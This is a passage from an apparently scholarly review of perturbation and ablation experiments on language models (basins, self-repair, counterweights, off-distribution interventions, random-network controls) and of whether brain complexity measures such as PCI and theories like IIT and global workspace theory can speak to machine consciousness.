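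Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret this as a sign of error correction. According to a common hypothesis, language models represent more features than they have dimensions, so each active feature also slightly activates others. To compute reliably, the network must suppress these small false signals while still responding to real ones. In a small artificial network whose true features they knew, p was between 3 and 3.4. It fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the tested directions only roughly matched the features, so the exponent for the true features of a language model may be higher than 2.3. They acknowledge that plateaus could have another cause, and that some directions with a high exponent do not behave like features.

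The 5 per cent difference in the exponent understates how much the directions differ, because the exponent is designed to exclude the model's sensitivity to each direction. It does this by dividing each push by that direction's own threshold. Without that correction, sensitivity varied between directions by a factor of up to about 70, measured by the change in the model's predicted probabilities. A weak response to one direction is therefore poor evidence about the others.

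### Basins around natural states

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, examined the space between plateaus. They took a circle of equally long activations that included two real ones, passed it through several layers, and measured where neighbouring points moved apart. Points near each real activation stayed relatively close together, while points between the two real activations spread apart. Each real activation therefore had its own basin, a region within which the layers keep differences small. Pairs of artificial activations with similar statistics usually shared one basin.

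Finlayson and colleagues also injected artificial activations into Llama and followed them through its layers. At first, the layers changed the length of these activations abnormally, often shrinking them where natural activations grow. After more layers, the growth approached the natural rate. They take this as evidence that the network moves unusual states back towards natural ones. The evidence is indirect, because a normal growth rate does not show that the layers restored any particular content.

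Steering experiments connect the basins to behaviour. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations from refusals and from helpful answers lay in different basins. When Finlayson and colleagues asked the model why the sky is blue and pushed the activation of only the first token of its reply into the refusal basin, the model refused. They also steered a model from English towards Chinese, choosing a separate strength for each token so that its activation landed in the lowest part of the neighbouring basin. On text unlike that used for tuning, this produced a Chinese token in 77.9 per cent of cases, compared with 74.8 per cent for the best fixed strength.

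The improvement is small, but it supports the idea that a perturbation's effect depends on which activation is perturbed. Perturbations of the same strength can leave one activation in its basin and move another into the next basin, and averaging over many tokens would hide this difference.

### Layers that oppose the layer before

Some of the damping happens in the next layer. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next layer adds. In five of seven model families, the two contributions pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If both are equally long, the second layer removes about a fifth of what the first one added. Contributions from layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

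The models acquire this opposition during training. In OLMo 7B it was absent after 5 per cent of training and had begun to appear after 21 per cent. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. The next layer cancelled changes almost completely within one set of directions and reinforced them within a smaller set.

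A disturbance of the first kind would largely vanish one layer later because the next layer takes it as input and writes the opposite. The fading is then a sign that the layers are closely coupled. GPT-2 has plateaus but lacks this systematic opposition between neighbouring layers, so the opposition cannot be the only source of damping.

### The discovery of self-repair

When researchers ablate a component, others often seem to make up for its loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model by comparing two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the score of the model's preferred next word, with every other component held fixed. The total effect is how much that score changes when researchers ablate the layer and let the rest of the network react. They expected ablation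 to lower the score by at least the direct effect, since it could also disrupt later layers, but the drop was usually smaller.

In one example, ablating the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute more. Several later feed-forward blocks normally lowered the score of the preferred word, and after the ablation they lowered it less. In the middle layers, these reactions together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. The developers had trained this model without dropout, a method that randomly disables units during training and to which some researchers had attributed such behaviour.

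McGrath and colleagues illustrate the ambiguity with two tiny networks. In each, a component writes a value x, say 5, and a later component adds its own value to the output.

| Later component | Output when intact | Output when x is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Erases x by adding −x | 5 − 5 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Adds a backup of 5 only if x is missing | 5 + 0 = 5 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

In both networks, the later component depends on x, but ablation does not change the output. Someone who looked only at the output would conclude that x had no influence.

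*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended the work to single attention heads, several model families and ordinary text. It defines self-repair as the part of a head's lost direct effect that does not appear in the final score. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Ablating a head sometimes even improved the prediction.

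Rushing and Nanda traced part of the compensation for a removed head to the final normalisation. Removing a head usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, so the normalisation scales up everything that remains. This offset roughly 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, though they treat that figure as only a rough indication. It can happen without any other component taking over the head's function.

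Another part of the self-repair came from neurons that erase some of a head's output. Suppose a head adds 1 to a word's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's response, so the score falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

### Counterweights that exist before the ablation

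Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components that seem to compensate for an ablation already respond to the ablated component in the intact network, and that ablation only moves them along a fixed line. An experimenter has to intervene at several strengths to see this line, because a single ablation gives only one point on it.

In one experiment, four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters classified statements as true or false. Each statement was paired with an otherwise identical one of opposite truth value. In each model, one or two neurons, called the core, accounted for 53 to 57 per cent of the effect on the answer. The core was then set to various doses, λ. At λ = 1 the core keeps its normal value, at −1 it takes its value from the opposite statement, and at 0 it takes the midpoint of the two, which carries no information about the answer.

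Suppose a core neuron has the value 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. The midpoint is 4, and each unit of dose is 2. The usual ablation, which sets the neuron to zero, is a dose of −2, twice as far from the midpoint as the false statement's value. For another pair with values of 5 and 4, the same ablation is a dose of −9. Zeroing a neuron across many inputs therefore applies different doses, none of which the experimenter chose.

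At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured E, the support that a later component gives to the correct answer. They replaced the component's activation with its value on the partner statement, at a matching dose, and recorded how much the gap between the scores for "true" and "false" shrank. A negative E means that the component opposes the correct answer. Between λ = −1 and λ = 1, the results approximately followed

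E(λ) = own + γλ

The intercept, own, is the component's contribution when the core's signal is absent. The slope, γ, measures how strongly the component depends on that signal. A component with a negative slope is called a counterweight, and one with a positive slope is called a relay.

| Neuron | own | γ | Core intact (λ = 1) | Signal removed (λ = 0) | Signal inverted (λ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
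| Mistral, layer 31 | −0.393 | −0.398 | −0.79 | −0.39 | about 0 |
| Gemma, layer 38 | −0.195 | −0.653 | −0.85 | −0.20 | 0.46 |
| Qwen, layer 27 | 0.149 | 0.049 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The Mistral neuron opposes the correct answer by 0.79 in the intact model and by 0.39 once the core's signal is gone. The neuron's function has not changed. Its opposition has fallen linearly with the signal that drives it, although a conventional ablation study would record the change of 0.40 as repair. The Gemma neuron begins to support the answer when the signal is inverted, but its response still follows the same linear relationship.

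A counterweight can support the answer before the disturbance. If *own* is 0.3 and γ is −0.1, the component contributes 0.2 in the intact model and 0.3 when the signal disappears. This increase would look like a backup taking over, as layer 20 seemed to do in the Chinchilla model, although nobody has tested whether the law holds there.

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 neurons and other small components downstream of the cores, and 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. They also tested GPT-2 small on sentences in which the model has to supply the right name. Seven of the ten attention heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, all as counterweights. Two others hardly responded, and the tenth had a curved response that became nearly straight when the experimenters also controlled another head between it and the core.

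The evidence that the response is gradual is stronger than the evidence that it is linear. Lines fitted to the responses at three doses predicted the responses at two intermediate doses fairly well, explaining 65 to 91 per cent of the variance, depending on the model. But interpolating between neighbouring measurements predicted them better, and most responses levelled off beyond λ = −1.

The coverage figures also come from a selected group of components. In the four larger models, Ahmad and colleagues studied only one task and chose components whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the changes they checked, but they swapped values, whereas Rushing and Nanda deleted them, and a swap need not shorten the residual stream. Their account therefore explains many cases of apparent repair, but not necessarily all.

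The slope is more informative about spread than the change in the final answer, because a component can have a non-zero slope only if the core's signal reaches it, directly or through other components. A relay and a counterweight of equal strength would cancel out, leaving the output unchanged even though the disturbance had reached both. Ablation can also understate a channel's effect for other reasons, as in He and Wu's two-route model.

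### States the network never enters

A disturbance can also give a misleading result by putting the network in a state that never occurs naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens. Suppose natural activity always stays within a circle of radius 1. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are natural states, but combining the first number of one with the second number of the other gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the circle. Transplanting part of a state can thus produce an unnatural combination even when each number in it is natural. The paper reports such deviations with three common intervention methods.

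A strong disturbance may also get no response because of its direction. If the next layer's weights map that direction to zero, a change along it has no effect on the layer, however large the change is. The layer may still respond to a disturbance in a different direction.

Other deviations activate pathways that are silent in normal use. Grant and colleagues construct a network that sorts states of four numbers into two classes, A and B. One of its hidden units computes

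x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄

and passes the result on only if it is positive. The natural states of class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), for which the result is 0. For the natural states of class B, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), it is −1 and −2. The unit is therefore always silent.

A common intervention adds the difference between the two class averages, here (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to turn a B into an A. It changes the first B state to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit's result is now 0.5, and the network outputs A. The other hidden units are inactive, so this output comes entirely from the unit that natural inputs never activate, but an experimenter would think they had found the signal for class A.

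A test can also err in the opposite direction, by missing a real effect. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a number supplied by the context. When that number is below 0.75, activating the unit only produces the expected answer, A. Between 0.75 and 1, the same intervention makes the network answer C, which no natural state would do at those values. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change, and tests run only below 0.75 would miss it.

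They recommend that experimenters report how far an intervention moves activity from its natural range and repeat the intervention in different contexts. Some experimenters train the intervention itself, for example by learning which directions carry a variable before swapping it. For these cases, they propose adding a training penalty for the distance between the altered state and an average of natural states that have the intended values. In a small artificial task, this cut their measure of deviation from 0.032 to 0.007 with no loss of accuracy. It also reduced deviation in a 7-billion-parameter language model.

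A smaller deviation makes hidden pathways less likely but does not rule them out. Grant and colleagues have no general method for deciding which deviations are harmful, because that depends on the claim an experimenter wants to support. For example, a deviation that leaves the output unchanged can still invalidate a claim about an intermediate layer.

### Testing more than one disturbance

Isolation, damping, compensation and a badly chosen disturbance can each cause a weak response, so a single weak response does not show that a part is isolated. An experimenter who wants to claim isolation has to vary the strength, direction and site of the disturbance, and compare the results with those of matched random disturbances.

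The disturbance should be tested at several strengths across the range of activity that the part shows on natural inputs. If the response stays flat and then jumps as strength increases, that suggests a plateau, while a steady change may indicate a relay or a counterweight. A response that appears only beyond the natural range may come from a pathway the network does not normally use, so it is weak evidence of ordinary communication.

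The test should include perturbations along directions that carry content the receiving part of the network could plausibly use. Random directions alone are a poor test because language models can be much less sensitive to them.

The result depends on where the network is disturbed and where the response is measured. Recording only the final output can miss a disturbance that the next layer cancels or that two later components offset. The experimenter should also measure the layers immediately after the disturbance, then repeat the test while holding the components suspected of compensating at their undisturbed values. If the output now changes more, those components had been weakening the response.

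*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) uses a matched control to study how a language model treats a name that appears for the second time. It replaces the residual stream at that position in two ways. One replacement is transplanted from a prompt that differs only in that name. The other is a random vector of the same length, drawn separately for each prompt and layer. Both disrupt the original state, but only the first brings in another identity, so comparing them separates the effect of the new identity from the effect of the disruption. The study also repeats the transplant in each of four groups of layers to test whether the result depends on the site.

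Finlayson and colleagues found that random vectors of natural length lie outside the basins of real activations, so a random vector may disrupt the network more than a transplant does, even when the two have equal length. A transplant from an unrelated text, or a push along the difference between unrelated prompts, is a useful second control because it preserves more of the structure of natural activity.

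The two isolated pairs of network A, from the first section, would pass all these tests. In a transformer, almost every part has some route to later ones, so an experimenter can usually show at most that the response stays small for every relevant direction and site tested within the natural range.

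## What goes wrong when a brain measure is applied to a network

PCI reduces a table of responses at different places and moments to a single number. To compute it on a transformer, an experimenter has to decide what counts as a place, what counts as a moment and how large a response must be to be included. Anatomy, physical time and background noise settle most of this in a brain, but in a network the experimenter is free to choose, and some choices determine the result before the experiment starts.

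### Which kind of time

Farid describes a language model as having three clocks, which count layers, training steps and generated tokens. Generating each token takes a full pass through the layers, and training changes the weights used in every pass. Recurrent and looped networks also have update steps. A disturbance can be brief on one clock and long-lasting on another.

In a single pass, layers usually stand in for time, but a model has a fixed number of them. In a 24-layer model, the response to a perturbation after layer 4 can last at most 20 more layers, and the response to one after layer 20 at most 4. The earlier perturbation's effect will seem more persistent even if the network damps both at the same rate, so it is fairer to compare the rate of change per layer. If a response is still strong in the last layer, the experimenter knows only that it lasted at least that long.

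Each layer has its own weights, so a response that shrinks at layer 12 may reflect that layer's weights rather than a general tendency to fade. *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) treats the whole row of tokens as the system's state, because attention links them. Recording only the disturbed token could therefore make a response seem to have faded when it has moved to other tokens.

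Counting tokens allows much longer recordings, but a recording at the newest token moves to a new position at every step, whereas an EEG electrode stays in one place. The context also grows with each token, so, as Farid points out, the model never returns to an earlier state. It can return to baseline only in a looser sense, such as writing the same recent tokens as before.

### Units that can be rotated

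A place in the cortex stays the same whatever coordinates an anatomist uses, but the individual numbers in a residual stream depend on the choice of coordinates. Suppose a stream has two units and its response to a perturbation is (1, 0). Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees changes that response to (0.71, 0.71). If the experimenter also rotates the weights that read from and write to the stream, and adjusts the normalisation to match, the network gives exactly the same outputs, but the response now reaches two units instead of one.

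The effect is larger in a realistic model. In a stream of 4,096 numbers, a rotation can turn a response of 1 in a single unit into a response of about 0.016 in every unit. Reach then rises from 1 unit to 4,096 if the cut-off is 0.01, but falls to 0 if it is 0.05.

*Transformer Dynamics* (2025) found that the activity of most units in the residual stream is strongly correlated from one layer to the next, even though the stream has no privileged set of axes. Each layer adds to what is already in the stream, which could produce the correlation by itself, so the correlation does not show that the units are meaningful places.

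Rotation does not change the length of a response, the angle between the responses to two different perturbations, or the number of independent directions in a set of responses. Kanai counted something close to this last number to tell a workspace from a hub. An experimenter can measure reach by counting parts with fixed boundaries, such as token positions, attention heads or experts. The hidden units of a feed-forward block also have fixed boundaries, because each passes through its own non-linear function and a rotation would change what the block computes.

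### A significance test without noise

Casali and colleagues needed a statistical test because brain activity fluctuates from trial to trial. A deterministic network has no such fluctuations, so any nonzero difference caused by the perturbation counts as significant.

If an experimenter records every nonzero response as 1, the resulting table can depend on the architecture alone. For example, the experimenter might perturb the residual stream at token 2, just after layer 1, in a four-layer model reading four tokens.

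| Token | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A trained model and a model with random weights would almost always both produce this table, so they would have the same complexity score. If the experimenter left out the places the kick cannot reach, every entry would be 1. As with network C, the rule Sinitsyn and colleagues used for weak brain responses would then set PCI to 0.

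An experimenter therefore has to choose a source of variation, which determines what the test means. Rounding errors set the smallest response worth counting. Repeating the perturbation on many prompts shows whether the response is consistent across inputs, and comparing it with random perturbations of the same size shows whether its direction matters. Sampling the model's words at random would test whether the response stands out from the ordinary variation in the model's text.

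### What the wiring guarantees and what it forbids

Layers only add to the residual stream, so the stream preserves a disturbance by default. If no component responds to the disturbance, it reaches the last layer unchanged and has the greatest possible persistence, even though the network has not processed it.

Trained models often stay fairly close to this default. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) cites earlier findings that a linear map relates the activity of neighbouring layers almost perfectly, and that developers can remove many layers with little loss. So a response that lasts through many layers is weak evidence that those layers process it.

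One remedy is to subtract the original kick from the response. If the kick is (1, 0) and the response ten layers later is (1.02, 0.30), the layers contributed (0.02, 0.30). The full response has a length of 1.06, but the layers' contribution has a length of 0.30. Both lengths are needed, because the contribution alone can also mislead. If the layers erase the kick completely, their contribution has a length of 1 even though the response is zero.

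A transformer's wiring also prevents a disturbance from travelling back to an earlier layer or an earlier token in a single pass. In the mice that Claar and colleagues studied, the late part of the response seemed to depend on the thalamus sending activity back to the cortex. A measure that increases with such exchanges would give every transformer a low score in a single pass, whatever it had learned. The disturbance can return to the early layers only if the model generates a token and reads it back in, so the recording has to include generated text.

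### Why the human cut-off does not transfer

The PCI cut-off of 0.31 is meaningful because researchers set it using people they knew to be conscious or unconscious. According to Sinitsyn and colleagues, the conscious cases included people who were awake, dreaming or under ketamine. The unconscious cases were people in non-REM sleep or under anaesthesia with three other drugs.

The cut-off is also specific to one procedure. When the Moscow group applied it to new patients, they kept the 60 electrodes, the method of analysis and the window of 8 to 300 milliseconds after the pulse. They set the pulse to produce at least 120 volts per metre at the cortex and adjusted the coil while watching the responses. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* describes how even the faster variant of PCI, which needs fewer electrodes, had to be compared with the original.

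Applying the measure to a network changes the pulse, the sensors, the time window and the noise test all at once, and no one agrees on which networks to treat as the known conscious and unconscious cases. All three of Phua's agents, including the one with no memory, scored above the human cut-off of 0.31, but we can't learn anything about the agents from that comparison.

Researchers can avoid the question of consciousness by calibrating a measure only for how far information spreads, but they then need networks in which they already know the extent of the spread. Without such networks, they may be tempted to borrow a target value from the brain.

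### A target from waking EEG, applied to GPT-2

Ugail and Howard (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, did this with GPT-2-medium, which has 24 blocks of layers. They had it write 256 tokens at a time under five conditions. In three of them, the intact model answered reasoning prompts, repeated a word or phrase, or answered the reasoning prompts at a temperature high enough to destabilise its writing. In the other two, a damaged model answered the reasoning prompts. One damaged model lacked 12 of the 16 attention heads in each of blocks 20 to 23, and the other had random noise added to the weights of those blocks.

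At every token, Ugail and Howard recorded 32 of the 1,024 numbers in the model's hidden state at each of blocks 1, 4, 7 and 10. They combined two properties of these recordings, the Hurst exponent and metastability, into an index. The Hurst exponent, H, measures how strongly a signal's fluctuations persist. It is 0.5 for uncorrelated noise and higher when high values tend to follow high values. Metastability measures how much the signals alternate between moving in step and moving independently.

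They did not treat a higher H as better. Instead, they scored its closeness to 0.7, a value they took from reports on waking EEG:

integration = exp(−(H − 0.7)² / (2 × 0.15²))

The index averages integration and metastability after rescaling each to have a mean of zero and the same spread across all 75 runs. Adding a sixth condition would therefore change every score, so the index cannot have a fixed cut-off.

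| Condition | Mean H | Index, all recorded blocks | Index, blocks 1 and 4 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact, reasoning | 0.721 | 0.411 | 0.196 |
| Intact, repetition | 0.672 | −0.575 | −0.787 |
| Intact, high temperature | 0.691 | −0.194 | −0.048 |
| Attention heads removed | 0.722 | 0.167 | 0.444 |
| Noise in the weights | 0.717 | 0.191 | 0.194 |

Ugail and Howard call 0.7 a heuristic choice, made because no calibration exists for transformers. Their earlier paper, *Quantifying the Dynamics of Consciousness using Hierarchical Integration, Organised Complexity and Metastability* (2025), scored simulated EEG with a similar formula, and its published values imply an optimum of about 0.36 and a width of about 0.12. Simulated waking had an H of 0.39, while simulated sleep and anaesthesia had about 0.81, so an optimum of 0.7 would be closer to sleep and anaesthesia than to waking.

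The formula used for GPT-2 would give the simulated waking brain an integration score of 0.11 and the sleeping one 0.77. Applying the earlier optimum to GPT-2 would also change the result. The mean H for reasoning would score about 0.01 and that for repetition about 0.03, so repetition would look more integrated. The earlier study's check on real EEG used only two channels from one night of one person's sleep.

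A more basic problem with the damaged models is that damage to blocks 20 to 23 can affect blocks 1 to 10 only by changing which token the model chooses, which the model then reads as input. Within a single pass, activity moves only from lower blocks to higher ones. If the damaged and intact models had read the same text, the recorded activity and the index would have been identical. Ugail and Howard acknowledge that the effect is indirect and suggest recording from the damaged blocks as well.

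The statistical evidence is also weak. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the high-temperature condition differed significantly from intact reasoning; the p-values for the two damaged versions were 0.113 and 0.125. In blocks 1 and 4, the model with missing heads scored more than twice as high as the intact one. The strength of the difference between reasoning and repetition is unclear, because the published standard errors imply a t statistic of about 7.9 but the reported value is 2.48.

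The simplest explanation for the differences between conditions is that the texts differed. A model that keeps writing the same word also keeps reading it, so its activity will tend to repeat. Farid found that GPT-2 writes coherent text only within a narrow range of temperatures, between repetition and incoherence, and for some prompts not at all. In *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025) detected several kinds of degenerate text by measuring how self-similar a text appears to a language model. To be useful, an index of internal organisation would have to reveal something that such measures of text do not.

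An experimenter could test this directly by saving the text from each condition and feeding it to the same intact model. If the index still differed between conditions, it would be responding to the text. To study the damage, the experimenter would feed the same text to the intact and damaged models and record from block 20 onwards.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers placed a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had deliberately left out a correction for the number of tests. Without one, if someone tests 1,000 unrelated signals at the 5 per cent level, about 50 will pass by chance.

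*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the mistake in a version of the language model BERT with random weights. When 300 sentences from film reviews passed through this untrained network, several patterns of activity correlated with whether the sentence was positive or negative, and a simple classifier could predict this from the activity to some extent. The network had learned nothing about sentiment, but a random network still passes on information about the words it receives, and those words are related to sentiment.

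Correcting for multiple tests would remove the chance correlations, but it does not help when an effect is well above chance and just as large in a random network. According to the paper, even causal methods, which intervene on a network instead of only observing it, have produced plausible explanations of random networks.

A perturbation to an untrained transformer also travels through the residual stream and changes later tokens, and the difference between the perturbed and unperturbed runs can grow from layer to layer. This response is real, so no statistical correction should remove it, but it isn't evidence that training has organised communication between modules. For that, an experimenter has to show that the trained network responds differently from an untrained one.

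### Choosing networks to compare with

An untrained copy shows how much of a response comes from the architecture and the input. *The Dead Salmons* suggests several less drastic comparisons, such as giving random weights to one block at a time or using copies saved partway through training. These saved copies can show when in training a pattern appears, as in Farid's study of the Pythia models.

One untrained copy is not enough for comparison, because random networks differ from one another. If the trained network scores higher than all B random networks, the p-value is 1/(B + 1), the smallest possible. This is 0.091 with 10 random networks and 0.048 with 20.

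Random controls can also be too destructive. If ablating random parts wrecks a model, similar damage from ablating a chosen part reveals little about that part. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) compared ablating groups of attention heads with ablating random heads from the same layers in several models. The random ablations scored 97.1 per cent on its measure of damage in GPT-Neo, compared with about 20 per cent in GPT-2-large, which the paper already considered high. A single dimension holds 43 per cent of the variation in GPT-Neo's residual stream, which may make the model unusually fragile. The paper treats its GPT-Neo result as a caveat and not as evidence.

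With a damaged copy of a network, the experimenter knows where the damage is but not how it should affect the spread of information. Removing heads may reduce the spread by cutting a route between modules, or increase it if those heads were suppressing a disturbance. A failing network can also become disorganised and score higher on a complexity measure, as may have happened with Phua's agents. A drop in the score therefore validates the measure only if the experimenter has an independent reason to expect one.

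Measures are best checked on networks built so that the right answer is known. He and Wu's reference networks were designed to contain either relay or recombination, and a measure of use should tell these apart. Kanai's included both a workspace and a hub that sends out a single pattern, and a measure of differentiated spread should tell those apart. There is little reason to apply a measure to a larger model if it fails such a test. Passing shows that the measure can work, but its cut-off still applies only to networks of similar size and design.

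Researchers can test a measure on a large model by blocking a route that information could take, so that they know what the result should be. Jaca and colleagues did this by letting each token attend only to itself. A measure of spread between tokens should then fall to zero, and if it doesn't, it is responding to something else.

### What a sound experiment reports

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, ask researchers to specify the quantity they want to know, the interventions that could reveal it and the explanations that their results cannot distinguish. They give the example of two iron filings that look and weigh the same, although only one is magnetised, so that the difference appears only when someone brings a magnet near. Similarly, two parts of a network may respond identically to one disturbance but differently to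 another.

Small details of an intervention can change the result. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared two ways of ablating the same attention heads, which changed the activity at different points in the block. One was correct, and the other came from existing code that nobody had checked. The damage scores from the two versions had a correlation of only 0.057, and their five most important heads did not overlap.

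The paper also shows why the choice of outcome measure matters. GPT-2 small got every question in an arithmetic test wrong before any ablation, so ablation could not lower its accuracy, though it could still change the probability the model gave to the correct answers.

A sound perturbation experiment reports:

- which claim it tests (reach, persistence, differentiation or use), and which other explanations would fit the same result
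- the exact value it changes, where in the computation it changes it, and the range of strengths it tries
- whether time means layers, tokens or update steps, and how long a response could have lasted at most
- which units it counts, and whether a rotation would change the count
- the source of variation behind its noise threshold, and the size of the response as well as the number of units above the threshold
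- how much of the response the architecture guarantees, and which routes it rules out
- the same measurement on at least 20 random networks, and on networks where the experimenter knows the answer
- whether the disturbed and undisturbed runs read the same text, and whether the outcome had room to rise or fall

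## What the result would say about consciousness

Suppose an experiment meets these standards and finds that a disturbance in a language model spreads widely, lasts, and takes a different form in each part, as the response to a magnetic pulse does in a waking brain. Someone could argue from this result that the model is conscious:

1. In people, complex responses to a pulse go together with consciousness.
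2. They do so because of some property of the brain, P.
3. The model has P.
4. Anything that has P is conscious, or at least more likely to be.

The human data support the claim about people, although they are weakest for patients who cannot respond. The rest of the argument depends on what P is, and theories of consciousness disagree about that.

### The brain data fit several theories

PCI grew out of integrated information theory (IIT). In *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, Marshall, Findlay and colleagues count PCI as a successful prediction of the theory, because IIT held that consciousness requires both integration and differentiation before anyone had measured them this way. In *Integrated information theory* (2026), Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues find it hard to imagine PCI without some version of the theory. But they argue that the results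 fit weaker versions equally well, including ones on which integration and differentiation merely accompany consciousness in brains. The results arguably fit global workspace theory too.

PCI is only a proxy for Φ, the quantity that IIT equates with the amount of consciousness. Barrett and colleagues distinguish a proxy from an approximation, whose error can be calculated. Newton's theory approximates a rocket's path because physicists can calculate how far its prediction departs from that of Einstein's theory. No formula connects PCI to Φ, just as none connects gross domestic product to living standards. Φ also isn't well defined for a brain, because its formula requires the probability of each next state given the present state alone, and in typical models of the brain the next state also depends on earlier ones.

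Negro and Mudrik argue in *Testing for consciousness beyond consensus cases* that PCI's validity now rests more on its practical success, for example in predicting which patients recover, than on IIT, the theory that inspired it. Someone who rejects IIT can therefore still trust PCI in a hospital, but has no reason yet to trust it on a language model, where it has no record of success.

### Integrated information theory and the hardware

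Proponents of IIT start from features they attribute to every experience, such as being unified and being this experience rather than another, and work out what a physical system would need to have such an experience. Their answer is cause-effect power, a system's ability to make a difference to itself. A measure called φs captures how much of this power the system would lose if it were divided at its weakest point. According to the theory, among overlapping sets of units, only the set with the highest φs, called a complex, is conscious.

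On this view, P belongs to the physical machine. *Consciousness* (2014) compares a simulated brain to a simulated giant star, which does not bend space-time around the computer running the simulation.

Marshall and colleagues support this with an example from *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024). A computer of 117 units simulates a target system of four binary units that influence one another. The computer stores the four values in registers and takes eight updates to work out each next state. Both systems go through the same sequence of states, but the four units form one complex with a high Φ for their number, while the computer as a whole has a φs of zero. It breaks up into 24 small complexes, each with a Φ of 6 or less. The researchers then simulated a second target with a different causal structure, and the computer's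 causal structure stayed much the same. Grouping the computer's parts into larger units didn't make its structure match the target's.

This example shows why a perturbation test on a simulated network would measure the wrong thing if IIT is right. If an experimenter changes one of the four stored values at the right point in the cycle, the computer calculates what the target would have done after the same change. A complexity index computed from the four values would therefore give the computer and the target the same score, even though IIT assigns them very different kinds of consciousness. To test the computer itself, the experimenter would have to disturb its physical components.

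*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) recounts that David Chalmers has asked why such a computer should have no consciousness at all, given that IIT involves evaluating every subsystem and selecting the ones with the most integrated information. A possible answer, based on the 24 complexes, is that pieces of the circuit can have tiny amounts of consciousness under IIT, but these have nothing to do with the mind that the program simulates.

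The theory allows for conscious machines. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) says that a silicon brain would be conscious in the same sense as we are if its physical causal structure closely resembled a natural brain's. Marshall and colleagues leave the question open for neuromorphic chips, which imitate the parallel organisation of nervous systems.

The case against consciousness in ordinary computers has two weak points. Barrett and colleagues point out that nobody has calculated Φ for any real physical system, so the conclusion about the processors that run language models is extrapolated from small idealised circuits. The case also relies on the theory's exclusion principle, under which a system can be conscious only at the level of description with the most integrated information. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, argue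 that without this principle a simulation could have experiences at its own, coarser level, whatever happens at the level of the transistors. Barrett and colleagues consider exclusion reasonable, but say it is arguably the only one of the theory's axioms that is not obvious from introspection.

Kanai and Ma argue that consciousness depends on a system's causal organisation, and that software can realise such an organisation as long as the organisation is more than an observer's description. Someone could label the states of a rock so that they match the steps of a computation, but poking the rock would not change those states as the computation requires. Kanai and Ma therefore distinguish a realised organisation from a merely described one by how the system responds to interventions. If consciousness depends only on this organisation, a simulation that realises the same organisation as a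 conscious system is also conscious. They acknowledge that this conclusion follows almost immediately from their definitions.

Perturbation tests on a running model matter most on this view, but a score like PCI is far too coarse. Kanai and Ma would compare how two systems respond to every relevant intervention at every relevant place. Two systems can have the same PCI while responding differently to almost all of those interventions.

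### Global workspace theory and the use of content

According to global workspace theory, a content is conscious when it enters the workspace and becomes available to many specialised processes, which can use it, for example, to report it, remember it or act on it. In most versions of the theory, this depends on the computation and not on the hardware, so tests on the running model bear directly on whether the model is conscious.

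The theory concerns contents, so a pulse of noise is not the best test of it. The transplants by He and Wu, in which three modules each used the same message differently, come closer to what the theory requires than any complexity score does. A model's reports of injected concepts are also relevant, since reporting a concept is one way of using it.

Showing that a workspace is enough for consciousness is harder. In *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025), Albantakis, who works on integrated information theory (IIT), contrasts two readings of this claim that the philosopher Jonathan Birch distinguished. On the cautious reading, global broadcast is enough for consciousness in healthy adults, but this implies nothing about machines. On the ambitious reading, competition between specialised modules for a workspace, combined with broadcast, is evidence of consciousness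 in any system.

The ambitious reading implies that some very small networks are conscious, because a network of two outer neurons joined to a small recurrent workspace already meets the theory's functional criteria. He and Wu's small model appears to meet them too. Supporters generally deny that such toy systems are conscious, so they need a further requirement. Albantakis objects that adding a minimum size merely to avoid the conclusion explains nothing. Until supporters settle on a requirement, evidence that a large model has a working workspace can raise the probability that it is conscious only for people who already give the ambitious reading some credence.

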